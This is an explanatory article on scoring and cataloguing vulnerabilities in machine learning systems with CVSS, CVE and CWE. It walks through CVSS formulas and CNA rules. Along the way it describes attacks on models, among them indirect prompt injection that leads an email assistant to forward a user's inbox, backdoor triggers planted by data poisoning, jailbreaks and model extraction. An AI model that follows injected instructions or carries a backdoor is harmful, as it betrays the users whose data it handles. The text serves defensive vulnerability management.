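# Scoring machine learning vulnerabilities with CVSS and its AI extensions

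## What a CVSS score measures and how it is calculated

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an open standard for rating the severity of vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, hardware or firmware that an attacker can exploit. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet and whether the attacker needs a login. The answers determine a score from 0.0 to 10.0. Vendors publish the score in their security advisories, and administrators use it to decide which flaws to fix first.

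The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a US government advisory body, introduced CVSS in 2004. A year later it asked the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to become the custodian, according to The Daily Swig's *Behind the scenes at the world's most popular security vulnerability scoring system* (2019). FIRST is a US-based non-profit that licenses the standard free to everyone, on condition that anyone who publishes a score also publishes the answers used to calculate it. A special interest group from vendors, universities and government agencies maintains the text. Versions 3.1 (June 2019) and 4.0 (November 2023) are both in use.

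FIRST wrote both versions for conventional products. Someone scoring a flaw in a machine learning model answers the same questions and uses the same arithmetic, even though the flaw lies in what the model learned from data and not in its code.

### Severity and risk

Severity depends on how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage follows. Risk also depends on how likely anyone is to try and what a particular organisation would lose. A flaw in a product has the same severity on a hospital's main server as on a test machine in a locked room, but the risk is very different.

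CVSS measures severity, and FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) tells analysts not to use it alone to assess risk. FIRST added this warning when it revised the standard in 2019, because people were using the main score where they needed a full risk assessment. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which republishes scores for most of the world, also states in its *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

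According to FIRST, the payment card industry adopted CVSS in 2007, and merchants who process cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or higher. Auditors probably like such a rule because a score is easy to check and the same for everyone. But the rule uses a severity rating as a pass mark, so a flaw on an isolated machine counts as much as one on a machine that faces the internet.

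FIRST splits the CVSS metrics into groups. The Base group covers the properties of a flaw that stay constant over time and across installations, assuming a reasonable worst case. Other groups adjust the score for current attacks and for the environment where the product runs. The vendor normally supplies the Base values, and the customer is supposed to supply the rest. The published score is usually the Base score alone, and many readers use it without adjusting it. Even when every metric is filled in, the score does not account for the number of people affected, potential financial losses, or threats to life and property, which FIRST places outside the scope of CVSS.

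### The base metrics in version 3.1

CVSS version 3.1 has eight base metrics. Four exploitability metrics describe how an attack works, three impact metrics describe the damage, and Scope describes whether the damage spreads. The values of every metric except Scope have numerical weights.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
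| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker does not control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (Low 0.68 and High 0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether harm crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed; no weight, but it decides which equation applies |
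| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much of each the attack destroys | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

Attack Vector is a proxy for the number of possible attackers, because far more people can send a packet to a device over the internet than can physically reach it. A malicious document that exploits a PDF reader counts as Local even if it arrived by email, since the flaw itself does not involve the network.

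Attack Complexity is Low when an attacker "can expect repeatable success". It is High when the attacker cannot succeed at will and must put measurable effort into preparing or carrying out the attack. FIRST tells analysts to assume an attacker who already knows the target's weaknesses, general configuration and default defences, so the difficulty of finding the flaw does not count. Choosing between the two values is usually quick for ordinary software, but not for a model on which the same attack succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

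Scope depends on security authorities, which are mechanisms, such as operating systems and sandboxes, that control access to files, memory and other resources. Scope is Changed if a flaw under one authority lets an attacker harm something under another. The standard example is a program that breaks out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, and reads the host's files.

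Among the impact metrics, Confidentiality and Integrity concern data, while Availability concerns the operation of the service. FIRST gives the example of an attacker who can change or delete every page of a website. This is a loss of Integrity only, since the web server still works but serves the wrong content. Analysts must also score only the final outcome they are confident the attacker can reach. If a flaw makes a web server disclose the administrator's password, the only impact counted in the Base score is the loss of Confidentiality, because it is unknown whether the attacker has anywhere to use the password.

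### One flaw by hand

A web application might mishandle a certain request so that anyone on the internet who sends it can run commands of their choice on the server, a flaw called remote code execution. In this example, the attacker needs no account and no help from a user, the attack works every time, and afterwards the attacker can read, alter or shut down everything the application controls. An analyst records the values of the eight base metrics in a line of abbreviations called a vector string. For this flaw it starts with the version label CVSS:3.1, followed by AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N for exploitability, S:U for Scope, and C:H/I:H/A:H for the impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

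FIRST defines the calculation in three stages. Stage one combines the three impact weights into an impact sub-score (ISS), stage two produces separate figures for impact and exploitability, and stage three adds those two figures.

```
ISS = 1 − [(1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Impact, Scope Unchanged = 6.42 × ISS
Impact, Scope Changed   = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

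Base score, Scope Unchanged = Roundup(min(Impact + Exploitability, 10))
Base score, Scope Changed   = Roundup(min(1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10))
Base score = 0 if Impact is 0 or less
```

Roundup means rounding up to one decimal place, so that 4.02 becomes 4.1. For the web application:

- ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 0.9148
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
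- Sum = 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8

On FIRST's scale, scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical, so this flaw is Critical. Its score is the highest possible with Scope Unchanged, because every other metric is already at its worst value. If Scope were Changed, the sum would exceed the cap and the score would be 10.0.

If the attack needs a user to click on something, the score drops from 9.8 to 8.8. If Attack Complexity is High instead, it drops to 8.1. Each additional impact metric set to High adds less to the score, because ISS multiplies together what is left after each loss. With one property at High and the other two at None, the score is 7.5. A second High raises it to 9.1, and a third raises it to 9.8. An attack that only makes a model give wrong answers, which most analysts would enter as a loss of Integrity, therefore cannot score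 above 7.5 while Scope is Unchanged.

The constants in the formula were fitted to expert judgement. The special interest group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the parameters until the formula roughly reproduced those bands. FIRST accepted deviations of up to 0.5, so a combination that the experts considered High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. There are 2,592 possible combinations of base values and at most 101 possible scores, so very different flaws often share a score. The score can still help sort flaws by severity, but a difference of 0.2 means little, and the standard doesn't define any sense in which a flaw scored 8.0 is "twice as bad" as one scored 4.0.

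Version 3.1 has two further groups of metrics. Temporal metrics multiply the Base score by factors for the state of exploit code, the availability of a fix and confidence in the report. If proof-of-concept code and an official fix are available, the score for the flaw above falls from 9.8 to 8.8. If the attack is only theoretical, an official fix is available and the report is doubtful, all three factors are at their lowest and the score falls to 7.8, which is still rated High.

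Environmental metrics let an organisation override the Base values for its own installation and rate how important confidentiality, integrity and availability are to it. Rating all three Low reduces the same 9.8 score to 8.0.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) keeps the general structure and the 0-to-10 range but revises several metrics and drops the formula.

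The old Attack Complexity metric mixed two sorts of obstacle, and v4.0 separates them. Attack Complexity now covers only deliberate defences that an attacker must get round, such as the randomisation of memory addresses. A new metric, Attack Requirements (AT), covers conditions that arise from how the system happens to run. It is Present if the attack depends on such conditions and None otherwise. FIRST's main example is a race condition, a flaw that an attacker can exploit only by getting an operation in at exactly the right moment, which may take many attempts. FIRST adds that Attack Complexity "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attacker needs. User Interaction also gains a third value. It is Passive if the victim only does something ordinary, like visiting a page, and Active if the victim must take a specific, conscious step, such as importing a file or dismissing a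 warning.

CVSS v4.0 removes the Scope metric, which analysts found hard to apply consistently and which forced them to describe harm in two places with one set of values. They now score confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw (VC, VI, VA), and again for any subsequent system, meaning anything outside the vulnerable system that suffers harm through it (SC, SI, SA). The difficulty is now in deciding where the vulnerable system ends. FIRST defines a system by its coherent function and set of security policies, and counts a part that serves only one system as belonging to that system, so a database that exists solely for a smart speaker is part of the speaker.

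The other metrics fall into three groups:

- Threat has a single metric, Exploit Maturity. Its values are Attacked, Proof-of-Concept and Unreported, and the customer sets it from current intelligence.
- Environmental works much as before, with overrides and requirements. It also has a value for cases where an exploit could injure people.
- Supplemental holds optional remarks that never alter the score, among them whether an attacker can automate the attack, how the system recovers afterwards, and how much effort a response takes.

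By default, CVSS v4.0 sets Exploit Maturity to Attacked and the three security requirements to High. The default requirement in v3.1 was Medium, so customers could use it to raise or lower a score, whereas in v4.0 they can only lower it. An unadjusted v4.0 score is therefore a deliberate worst case. FIRST wants people to label it CVSS-B, for Base, and to use CVSS-BT, CVSS-BE or CVSS-BTE when the score includes Threat values, Environmental values or both. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that customers add both.

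### Scoring by lookup

CVSS v4.0 replaces the equations with a ranking by experts. The special interest group sorted the roughly 15 million possible combinations of Base, Threat and Environmental values into 270 classes of comparable severity, called macrovectors. Experts compared examples from the classes, and the group used those comparisons to order the classes from least to most severe. It then set the boundaries between Low, Medium and the other ratings to match the bands of v3.x, and spread the classes in each band across that band's scores.

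An analyst, or in practice a web calculator, finds a flaw's macrovector by assigning the flaw a level in each of six groups of metrics, with 0 as the most severe. The web application's vector string now starts with CVSS:4.0, followed by AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N for the attack, VC:H/VI:H/VA:H for harm to the vulnerable system, and SC:N/SI:N/SA:N for harm elsewhere. Its levels are as follows.

| Group | Metrics | Number of levels | Level for this flaw |
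|---|---|---|---|
| EQ1 | AV, PR, UI | 3 | 0: over the network, with no privileges and no user |
| EQ2 | AC, AT | 2 | 0: no obstacle of either kind |
| EQ3 | VC, VI, VA | 3 | 0: VC and VI both High |
| EQ4 | SC, SI, SA | 3 | 2: no High impact elsewhere |
| EQ5 | Exploit Maturity | 3 | 0: Attacked, by default |
| EQ6 | VC, VI, VA with the security requirements | 2 | 0: High requirements, by default |

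The macrovector is therefore 000200. EQ3 and EQ6 overlap and have only five possible joint levels, so there are 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 macrovectors in total. FIRST keeps the score of each one in a file in its reference calculator. An unofficial practitioners' guide, *v3.1 vs v4.0*, rescores a flaw of exactly this kind in the wiki software Confluence and gets 9.3, which is half a point below the v3.1 score and still Critical. The guide attributes the drop to a more precise treatment of flaws whose harm stays within one system.

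The looked-up score belongs to the most severe vector in the class, or macrovector. The calculator slightly lowers the score of any other vector in the class by interpolation. For each group, it counts the single steps between the flaw's vector and the most severe one, divides by the greatest number of steps possible within the class, and multiplies by the difference in score between this macrovector and the next one down. It leaves out any group that has no lower macrovector, averages the results for the rest, subtracts that average from the looked-up score and rounds to one decimal place.

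The deduction for the web application flaw is zero. The flaw matches the most severe vector in its class in every group except EQ4, where that vector has Low impact on other systems and the flaw has none. The calculator deducts nothing for this difference because level 2 is the least severe level in EQ4. An otherwise identical flaw that also did minor damage to other systems, with SC, SI and SA all at Low, would therefore get the same 9.3.

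EQ2, which has only two levels, behaves similarly. Other things being equal, a flaw scores the same whether it has Attack Complexity at High, Attack Requirements at Present, or both. Version 4.0 describes a flaw in more detail than v3.1, but the score does not reflect all of that detail. Vector strings are therefore a better basis than scores for comparing two flaws, and v3.1 and v4.0 scores should not be ranked in the same list.

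### The catalogues around the score

CVSS is commonly used alongside Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A CVE identifier, such as CVE-2004-0230, refers to one vulnerability in one product or shared component, so vendors, customers and scanning tools can all use the same label for the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which include software companies, open-source projects and national response teams, assign the identifiers. Each CNA may assign them only within a stated scope, typically its own products.

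The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds data to CVE records, including CVSS scores. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can also supply a score with the record, so one CVE entry may have two scores, which sometimes differ. NVD shows v4.0 scores from both its own analysts and outside contributors. NVD's own scores are typically Base scores, without Threat or Environmental values.

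The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of mistake. CWE-79, for example, is cross-site scripting, in which a web page passes on an attacker's script to other visitors. Thousands of CVE entries point to CWE-79. CVE identifies an individual flaw, CWE classifies it by type, and CVSS rates its severity. CVSS does not require a CVE identifier, and anyone may score anything that fits the metrics. But most scanners and dashboards look flaws up by CVE number, so a score without one tends not to reach the people who use those tools.

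### Attacks on models, and why a patch is different

A machine learning model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model's outputs fit the training data. Four kinds of attack exploit the trained model.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. A few stickers on a road sign can make an image classifier misread it, and changes to a digital image can be too faint for a person to notice. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which changes will work best. Without the weights, an attacker can send many queries and observe the outputs, or develop the attack on a similar model, since it may also work on the target.

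Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads for someone else. For example, an assistant that summarises email may read a message with instructions to forward the rest of the inbox.

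In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data before or during training so that the finished model misbehaves. Often the model misbehaves only when the input contains a hidden trigger, such as a particular phrase or a small pattern in an image, so it passes ordinary tests.

In model extraction, the attacker copies a model's weights or behaviour by querying it, usually by collecting many answers and training a second model on them. The owner loses something expensive to make. The copy also makes it easier to develop adversarial examples against the original.

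The web application's developers find the faulty request handler, correct it, and run the old exploit against the new version, where it fails every time. They publish a version number, so any administrator can tell whether a given server has the flaw. A model that misreads stickered road signs has no equivalent line of code to correct. Its developers can train it further on examples of the attack, which usually makes that attack succeed less often. But the same training changes weights that the model uses for everything else, and a somewhat different sticker may still work. However, software patches are sometimes incomplete too, and much of the code around a model is ordinary code. For example, removing the email assistant's permission to forward messages stops that particular theft completely, whatever the model has learned.

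Still, some CVSS terms assume ordinary patching. In v3.1, the Remediation Level metric, one of the three Temporal metrics, has the value Official Fix for what FIRST calls a "complete vendor solution". Suppose a vendor retrains its model and an attack that used to work nine times in ten now works once in twenty. The update is official and not temporary, but it isn't complete, so the analyst has to choose a value that doesn't quite fit. Version 4.0 has no Remediation Level, so analysts can only record the improvement in another metric, if at all.

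## Deciding whether a flaw in a model gets a CVE identifier

Few administrators see a flaw's score unless the flaw has a CVE identifier. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) decide which flaws get one, following the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The version in force since 25 August 2026 has one rule about AI, which forbids CNAs to decide solely on the type of technology. A CNA therefore cannot assign or refuse an identifier only because the flaw is in a machine learning model.

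### The rules as an ordered test

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

"Product" has a broad meaning here. A CNA can publish a record for a service that runs only on the supplier's machines, or for a specification that other products implement. The record must name at least one affected product, and it can locate the flaw in a module or a single function. Products that were never publicly available should not get identifiers, which rules out a model that a company trains for its own staff. The rules do not exclude a published file of weights.

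Most of a CNA's decision comes down to four questions, and for a model it helps to take them in this order:

1. Does the attack violate a security policy?
2. Which product holds the flaw?
3. Can someone fix it, and separately from other flaws?
4. Would an identifier help users act?

A wrong output does not violate a security policy by itself. CNAs should not count behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact, such as a translation model garbling an oddly spelled sentence. A wrong output from a model that decides whether a face unlocks a phone can violate a security policy, because that model controls access. The policy can be implicit, so a flaw may still be a vulnerability even if the supplier has promised nothing. If the supplier itself calls the problem a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree.

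A CNA should not count the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. This rule probably excludes more reports about models than any other. Spam filters, malware classifiers and chatbot prompt filters are all inherently imperfect, so getting one message past a spam filter is not enough to show a vulnerability.

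Deciding which product has the flaw takes more work for a model than for ordinary software. Suppose an indirect prompt injection makes an email assistant forward its user's inbox. The flaw could belong to the model that followed the instruction, or to the application that let the model send mail without the user's approval. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs, must decide for itself whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it decides that it is, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier.

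The number of identifiers depends on what the affected products have in common:

- If they share the vulnerable code, one identifier covers them all.
- If they rely on the same functionality or specification and there is a secure way to use it, each vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier.
- If there is no secure way to use it, a single identifier covers the functionality itself.

The CVE rules do not specify whether a file of weights counts as code, so a CNA has to use its judgement when many products contain the same model.

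CNAs should assign identifiers "whether or not a Fix is available". Fixes matter mainly for counting, since two flaws that suppliers can fix independently should get two identifiers. If retraining makes an attack succeed less often without stopping it, the CNA may treat the remaining weakness as a new vulnerability or keep it under the old identifier.

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should disclose a flaw and assign an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the supplier must act or assess the risk. An identifier is more useful to users when they have to act themselves. Everyone who has downloaded a flawed model must replace their copy, whereas the supplier of a hosted model can replace it without customers having to install anything. A CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should err on the side of assigning an identifier.

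### Early precedents

In 2020, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University group that helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerabilities, published note VU#425163 on a machine learning flaw. The flaw affects classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting a model's weights to reduce its errors. An attacker who controls the input can make such a classifier give an arbitrary wrong answer. Although CERT/CC is a CNA, it tracked the problem only under its own number and listed no CVE identifier.

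A flaw in Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial mail filter, received the identifier CVE-2019-20634. The filter wrote its classifier's scores into the headers of the messages it processed. Researchers collected those scores, trained a copy of the classifier on them, and used the copy to learn how to word a malicious message so that it would get through. This was a model extraction attack followed by evasion. The case would probably pass the current rule on imperfect detection, because the record lists the mail filter as the product and the leak of scores is a specific flaw in how that filter works.

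Apple's CVE-2019-8760 comes closer to an identifier for a model. It covers a flaw in Face ID, the iPhone's face recognition, which Apple said it fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple gave no details, so outsiders can't tell how it decided that the improved models were good enough.

### Identifiers for algorithms or for trained models

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough study of the question, and three of the CERT/CC note's four authors worked on it. It uses two thought experiments to examine what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers. One assigns the identifier to a learning algorithm, with VU#425163 as the example, and the other assigns it to a single trained model.

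Their example for a trained model is a T-shirt, designed by other researchers, with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. Both detectors are available already trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs, and Spring and colleagues concluded that at least two downloadable versions were vulnerable. They gave the flaw an imaginary identifier, CVE-tee, and followed both examples through the six stages of vulnerability management.

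| Stage | Flaw in a learning algorithm | Flaw in one trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Academic researchers become vulnerability finders overnight; few algorithms to cover | The same influx; every released model would have open identifiers |
| Report intake | Analysts need new skills; the example scores 10.0 | Far more identifiers, most of them probably Critical; hard to decide which copies and derivatives share one |
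| Analysis | Root cause unknown; suppliers rarely list the algorithms in their products | Root cause unknown, but analysts have a particular file and a particular attack to study |
| Coordination | No clear owner to notify | Nobody has a list of the products that use the model; researchers may become reluctant to share models |
| Disclosure | Academics publish without warning, while security teams expect notice | The same conflict |
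| Response | Simple scans are unlikely to find the flaw; only general advice is available | Detection is still hard, but advice can be specific |

The two cases differ most usefully at the response stage. For gradient descent in general, an analyst can only tell people to guard the inputs or check the outputs. For the T-shirt, an analyst can suggest infrared cameras, because a heat pattern that fools the model is much harder to make than a printed one. A site could also require a uniform and have people enforce it.

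Both cases receive severe scores under CVSS. Spring and colleagues scored VU#425163 with version 3.1 and set every exploitability metric to its worst value. They marked Scope as Changed because fooling the model changes how the car or robot around it behaves. They set Integrity to High for the misclassification, Availability to High because a misled car could crash, and Confidentiality to None. The resulting score is 10.0. Without the crash, Availability would be None and the score would be 8.6.

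They doubted that 10.0 was reasonable. Analysts using CVSS score a reasonable worst case, and an algorithm has so many possible uses that one of them is nearly always terrible. A trained model is more specific, but they still expected most models to score above 9.0 because people put the same model in many different products. They hypothesized that the fault lies with CVSS, which had drawn similar complaints over medical devices, robots and industrial control systems. The argument is plausible, but it rests on one worked score rather than a comparison of many.

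Spring and colleagues also checked VU#425163 against each clause of the 2020 CNA rules. Gradient descent has no vendor who could settle the matter by admitting a flaw. They treated a classifier's acceptable error rate as a security policy, which an attacker violates by supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare. They compared the case with floating-point arithmetic, the standard way computers handle fractions. It has known errors, but programmers know how to use it safely, so each program that uses it unsafely gets its own identifier. Nobody knew a safe way to train a model by gradient descent, so the rules supported assigning one identifier to the method as a whole.

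Even so, several analysts at CERT/CC thought that the flaw belonged in CWE, as a type of mistake. They argued that an algorithm has no owner and that attackers can't reach every model that uses it. Many organisations also have policies requiring them to fix known vulnerabilities promptly, and in practice "known" tends to mean having a CVE identifier. If the flaw had an identifier but no remedy, these organisations would have an item they could not close. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation.

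The current rules support the analysts somewhat more than the old ones did. In 2020 the CVE Program said it had no strict definition of a vulnerability. It now requires an instance of a weakness in a product, and a method the whole field uses looks more like a weakness than an instance of one. But the rule about functionality with no secure use remains, and the program still cites CVE-2004-2761, an identifier for the broken cryptographic algorithm MD5, as a valid example. It says MD5 became insecure as the world around it changed. Spring and colleagues made a similar point about stickers on stop signs, which did not threaten machine learning systems until there were self-driving cars.

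### NVIDIA's case against identifiers for models

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes frameworks and models, argues that models should almost never get CVE identifiers. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a model to a database. In blind SQL injection, an attacker inserts commands into a website's database queries and extracts the database's contents one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the website that passed on the queries. On this view, a model that answers a hostile input is also working as designed, and any identifier should go to the application that let the input through.

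A CNA can apply the argument with two questions. Has the model failed at its intended function, computing outputs from inputs, in a way that violates a security property? And is the issue specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it, or would the identifier merely restate an attack that works on all models? NVIDIA expects the answer to both to be no in almost every case, and works through the main attacks to show it:

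- Model extraction depends on unlimited queries or overly detailed outputs, which the application can restrict.
- Attacks that recover training data exploit what the model memorised, and NVIDIA wants query monitoring or privacy techniques at the level of the whole system.
- Adversarial examples and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot past its restrictions, succeed because the application does not detect or contain them.
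- Malicious code that runs while a model loads is a flaw in the file format or the framework, and a safer format removes it.

The exception is deliberate poisoning, where an attacker plants a backdoor during training. The resulting weights are a particular file with a reproducible fault, and NVIDIA accepts that an identifier may be worthwhile, though it would still often prefer supply chain checks, such as verifying where the data came from. The CNA rules also permit an identifier here, since a CNA may treat a product that someone has modified to become malicious as having a vulnerability.

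The argument is strong for extraction. In CVE-2019-20634, for example, Proofpoint could remove the scores from the headers without changing the classifier. The argument is weaker on what the CVE Program requires. NVIDIA describes CVE identifiers as a means of tracking "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but the current rules direct CNAs to assign them whether or not a fix exists. An attack that works on every model isn't necessarily ruled out either, because the rules call for one identifier when there's no secure way to use some functionality.

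The SQL comparison also leaves out an important difference. A web developer can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, but an application developer has no equivalent way to separate a harmless image from an adversarial one. Spring and colleagues reported in 2020 that every trained model remained vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. If a secure way to use the model exists, the applications that fail to use it have the flaw, as NVIDIA argues. Otherwise, telling each application developer to filter the inputs makes them responsible for something nobody knows how to do completely.

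### The case for tracking flaws in models

The practical argument for giving a model flaw a CVE identifier is that security teams work from lists of these identifiers. Spring and colleagues observed that US agencies usually take an order to patch known vulnerabilities to mean those in the NVD. A flaw described only in an academic paper is not on these lists. Trained models also suit a catalogue better than algorithms do, because they have versions and some stay in use for years (the YOLOv2 models had been available since 2016).

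Flaws can also be tracked outside CVE. In 2024 Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, a reporting process for AI modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities but open to flaws that are not security problems. Suppliers would publish extended model cards stating what a model is for and how it should behave, and reporters could test the model against them. An independent panel would settle disputes over whether a report describes a real flaw. The cards would help with the security policy question, because both sides could refer to a written statement of intended behaviour. However, vulnerability scanners would include these flaws only if they adopted the new records.

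The T-shirt illustrates the two positions. Suppose a company sells a night alarm for warehouse yards that uses the downloaded YOLOv2 weights to detect people. A burglar in the patterned shirt walks past the camera and the alarm doesn't sound. The alarm exists to detect intruders, so the shirt defeats its implicit policy. The company could reply that every detector misses some people, but a printed pattern that reliably hides its wearer from one detector looks more like a specific flaw than ordinary imperfection.

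The answers to NVIDIA's two questions are that the model calculated its output as trained and that some pattern will fool any detector. The identifier therefore goes to the alarm system, whose makers had it rely on one camera and one model alone. They can add an infrared sensor and release a new version, and customers can check whether they have the new version. NVIDIA's approach works well for this one product.

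Assigning the identifier to a product works less well for other products with the same weights. Each maker learns that the shirt hides its wearer only if somebody tests that maker's product. If the identifier belonged to the weights, any maker with an inventory of its components could look it up, as it would for a vulnerable software library. Some matches would be irrelevant, since a shop that counts visitors loses little if its system misses one, but security teams already deal with irrelevant matches for libraries.

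NVIDIA's exception for backdoors is hard to limit to backdoors, because the YOLOv2 weights are also a particular file and the shirt reproducibly defeats them. The difference is that replacing backdoored weights with clean ones removes the trigger, while replacing YOLOv2 gives the user another detector that a different shirt will fool. An identifier for the shirt is therefore less useful than one for a backdoor, but makers can still learn from it which attack to test and that a visible-light camera is not enough.

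A scorer can reasonably assign the CVE identifier to the application when changing the application fixes the flaw, and to the model weights when a particular attack can be reproduced against a published weights file that several products use. The general vulnerability of models to adversarial examples belongs in CWE.

### What CNAs and the CVE Program do in practice

OpenAI (2025) is the CNA for its own products, and its assignment policy of 20 November 2025 excludes model behaviour. Jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and policy bypasses go to separate safety channels. When outsiders report technical flaws, OpenAI will generally assign identifiers to those in software it distributes, but generally not to those on its own servers. The flaws must also be exploitable and ones that OpenAI considers important.

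A prompt injection that steals emails through an AI assistant compromises confidential data, so the exclusion for model behaviour and content does not apply. But if the assistant runs on OpenAI's servers, the flaw still would not normally get an identifier, because it is in a hosted service. The CVE Program itself allows identifiers for flaws in hosted services and has a tag for them.

OpenAI's decision is not final. If a flaw has been publicly disclosed, the CNA rules treat a CNA's advance statement that it won't assign an identifier as a refusal, so a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. A researcher could use this process for a model flaw, but a CNA's decision also carries weight, and the rules leave the Root plenty of room to agree with OpenAI.

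On 1 October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed more specific guidance, a draft playbook from the CVE AI Working Group to help organisations that release AI products decide when a flaw should get an identifier. The draft covered prompt injection, as well as deserialisation bugs that run an attacker's code when a saved model is loaded. The group placed most issues in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. Board members had not yet decided whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or a blog post, and they wanted a clearer distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits.

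The playbook does not bind CNAs in that form. The binding rules are still the Board-approved ones of August 2026. Their revision history lists no change specific to AI, though it includes a clarification of the rule on imperfect detection. The CVE Program (2026) held a public forum on 30 July 2026 about AI tools that find vulnerabilities in software. Participants described more reports, more duplicates and more false positives. A CNA short of time for ordinary reports may have little left for arguing about where a model ends and an application begins.

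### Weakness types and the number of AI records

A CVE record must give the type or cause of its vulnerability, and CNAs should use CWE for this where possible. CWE-1039 covers automated recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs inadequately, so it applies to the T-shirt and the stickered road sign. When Spring and colleagues wrote, it was the only CWE entry on attacks against machine learning. They compared it with a list of 11 deliberate ways to make a machine learning system fail, which researchers at Microsoft and Harvard had compiled, and concluded that CWE needed at least ten more entries.

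MITRE, the non-profit that maintains CWE, has since added weakness types for generative AI. CWE-1427 covers applications that build a language model's prompt from outside text without neutralising instructions in that text, and CWE-1426 covers applications that use a generative model's output without validating it properly. Both describe a mistake by the application's developer, so classifying a prompt injection under CWE-1427 suggests that the application is the flawed product.

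Records of attacks on models are still rare. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 with a system of several AI agents in an actor-critic pattern, where one component proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system classified each record as unrelated to AI, an ordinary vulnerability in the AI supply chain, or an adversarial attack on AI, then matched the adversarial records to NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

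About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Two thirds of these were supply chain flaws, and adversarial records made up 0.52% of all records, or roughly 670. Maugeri found that adversarial records became more numerous from 2024, and that some kinds of attack in the NIST taxonomy were underrepresented.

The smaller figure is sensitive to classification errors. If the system had wrongly put one in 200 of the unrelated records in the adversarial category, those errors would account for about 630 records. The count also excludes model flaws that CNAs turned down or researchers never reported. It is good evidence that the catalogue contains few attacks on AI, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often such flaws occur.

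Spring and colleagues expected trained models to receive no more than several hundred identifiers a year. That would have been a small addition to the roughly 20,000 identifiers that CNAs assigned in 2019. It would be an even smaller share of the more than 67,000 records that CNAs had published in 2026 by 18 September (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), but the estimate dates from before large language models became common products.

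### Who supplies the score

The CNA rules do not require a CVE record to include a CVSS score. For years this mattered little, because NIST aimed to score every submitted vulnerability itself, whether or not the CNA had done so. If a model's supplier rated a flaw Medium, for example, readers could compare that with the rating of a NIST analyst who had no stake in the product.

On 15 April 2026, NIST began adding scores, product lists and other details only to CVE records that meet its priority criteria (NIST, 2026). *NIST Shifts the NVD to a Risk-Based Model Under CVE Pressure* (2026), a blog summary, lists the priorities as actively exploited flaws, federal systems and critical software. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST's analysts added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025,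 more than in any previous year, but still fell behind.

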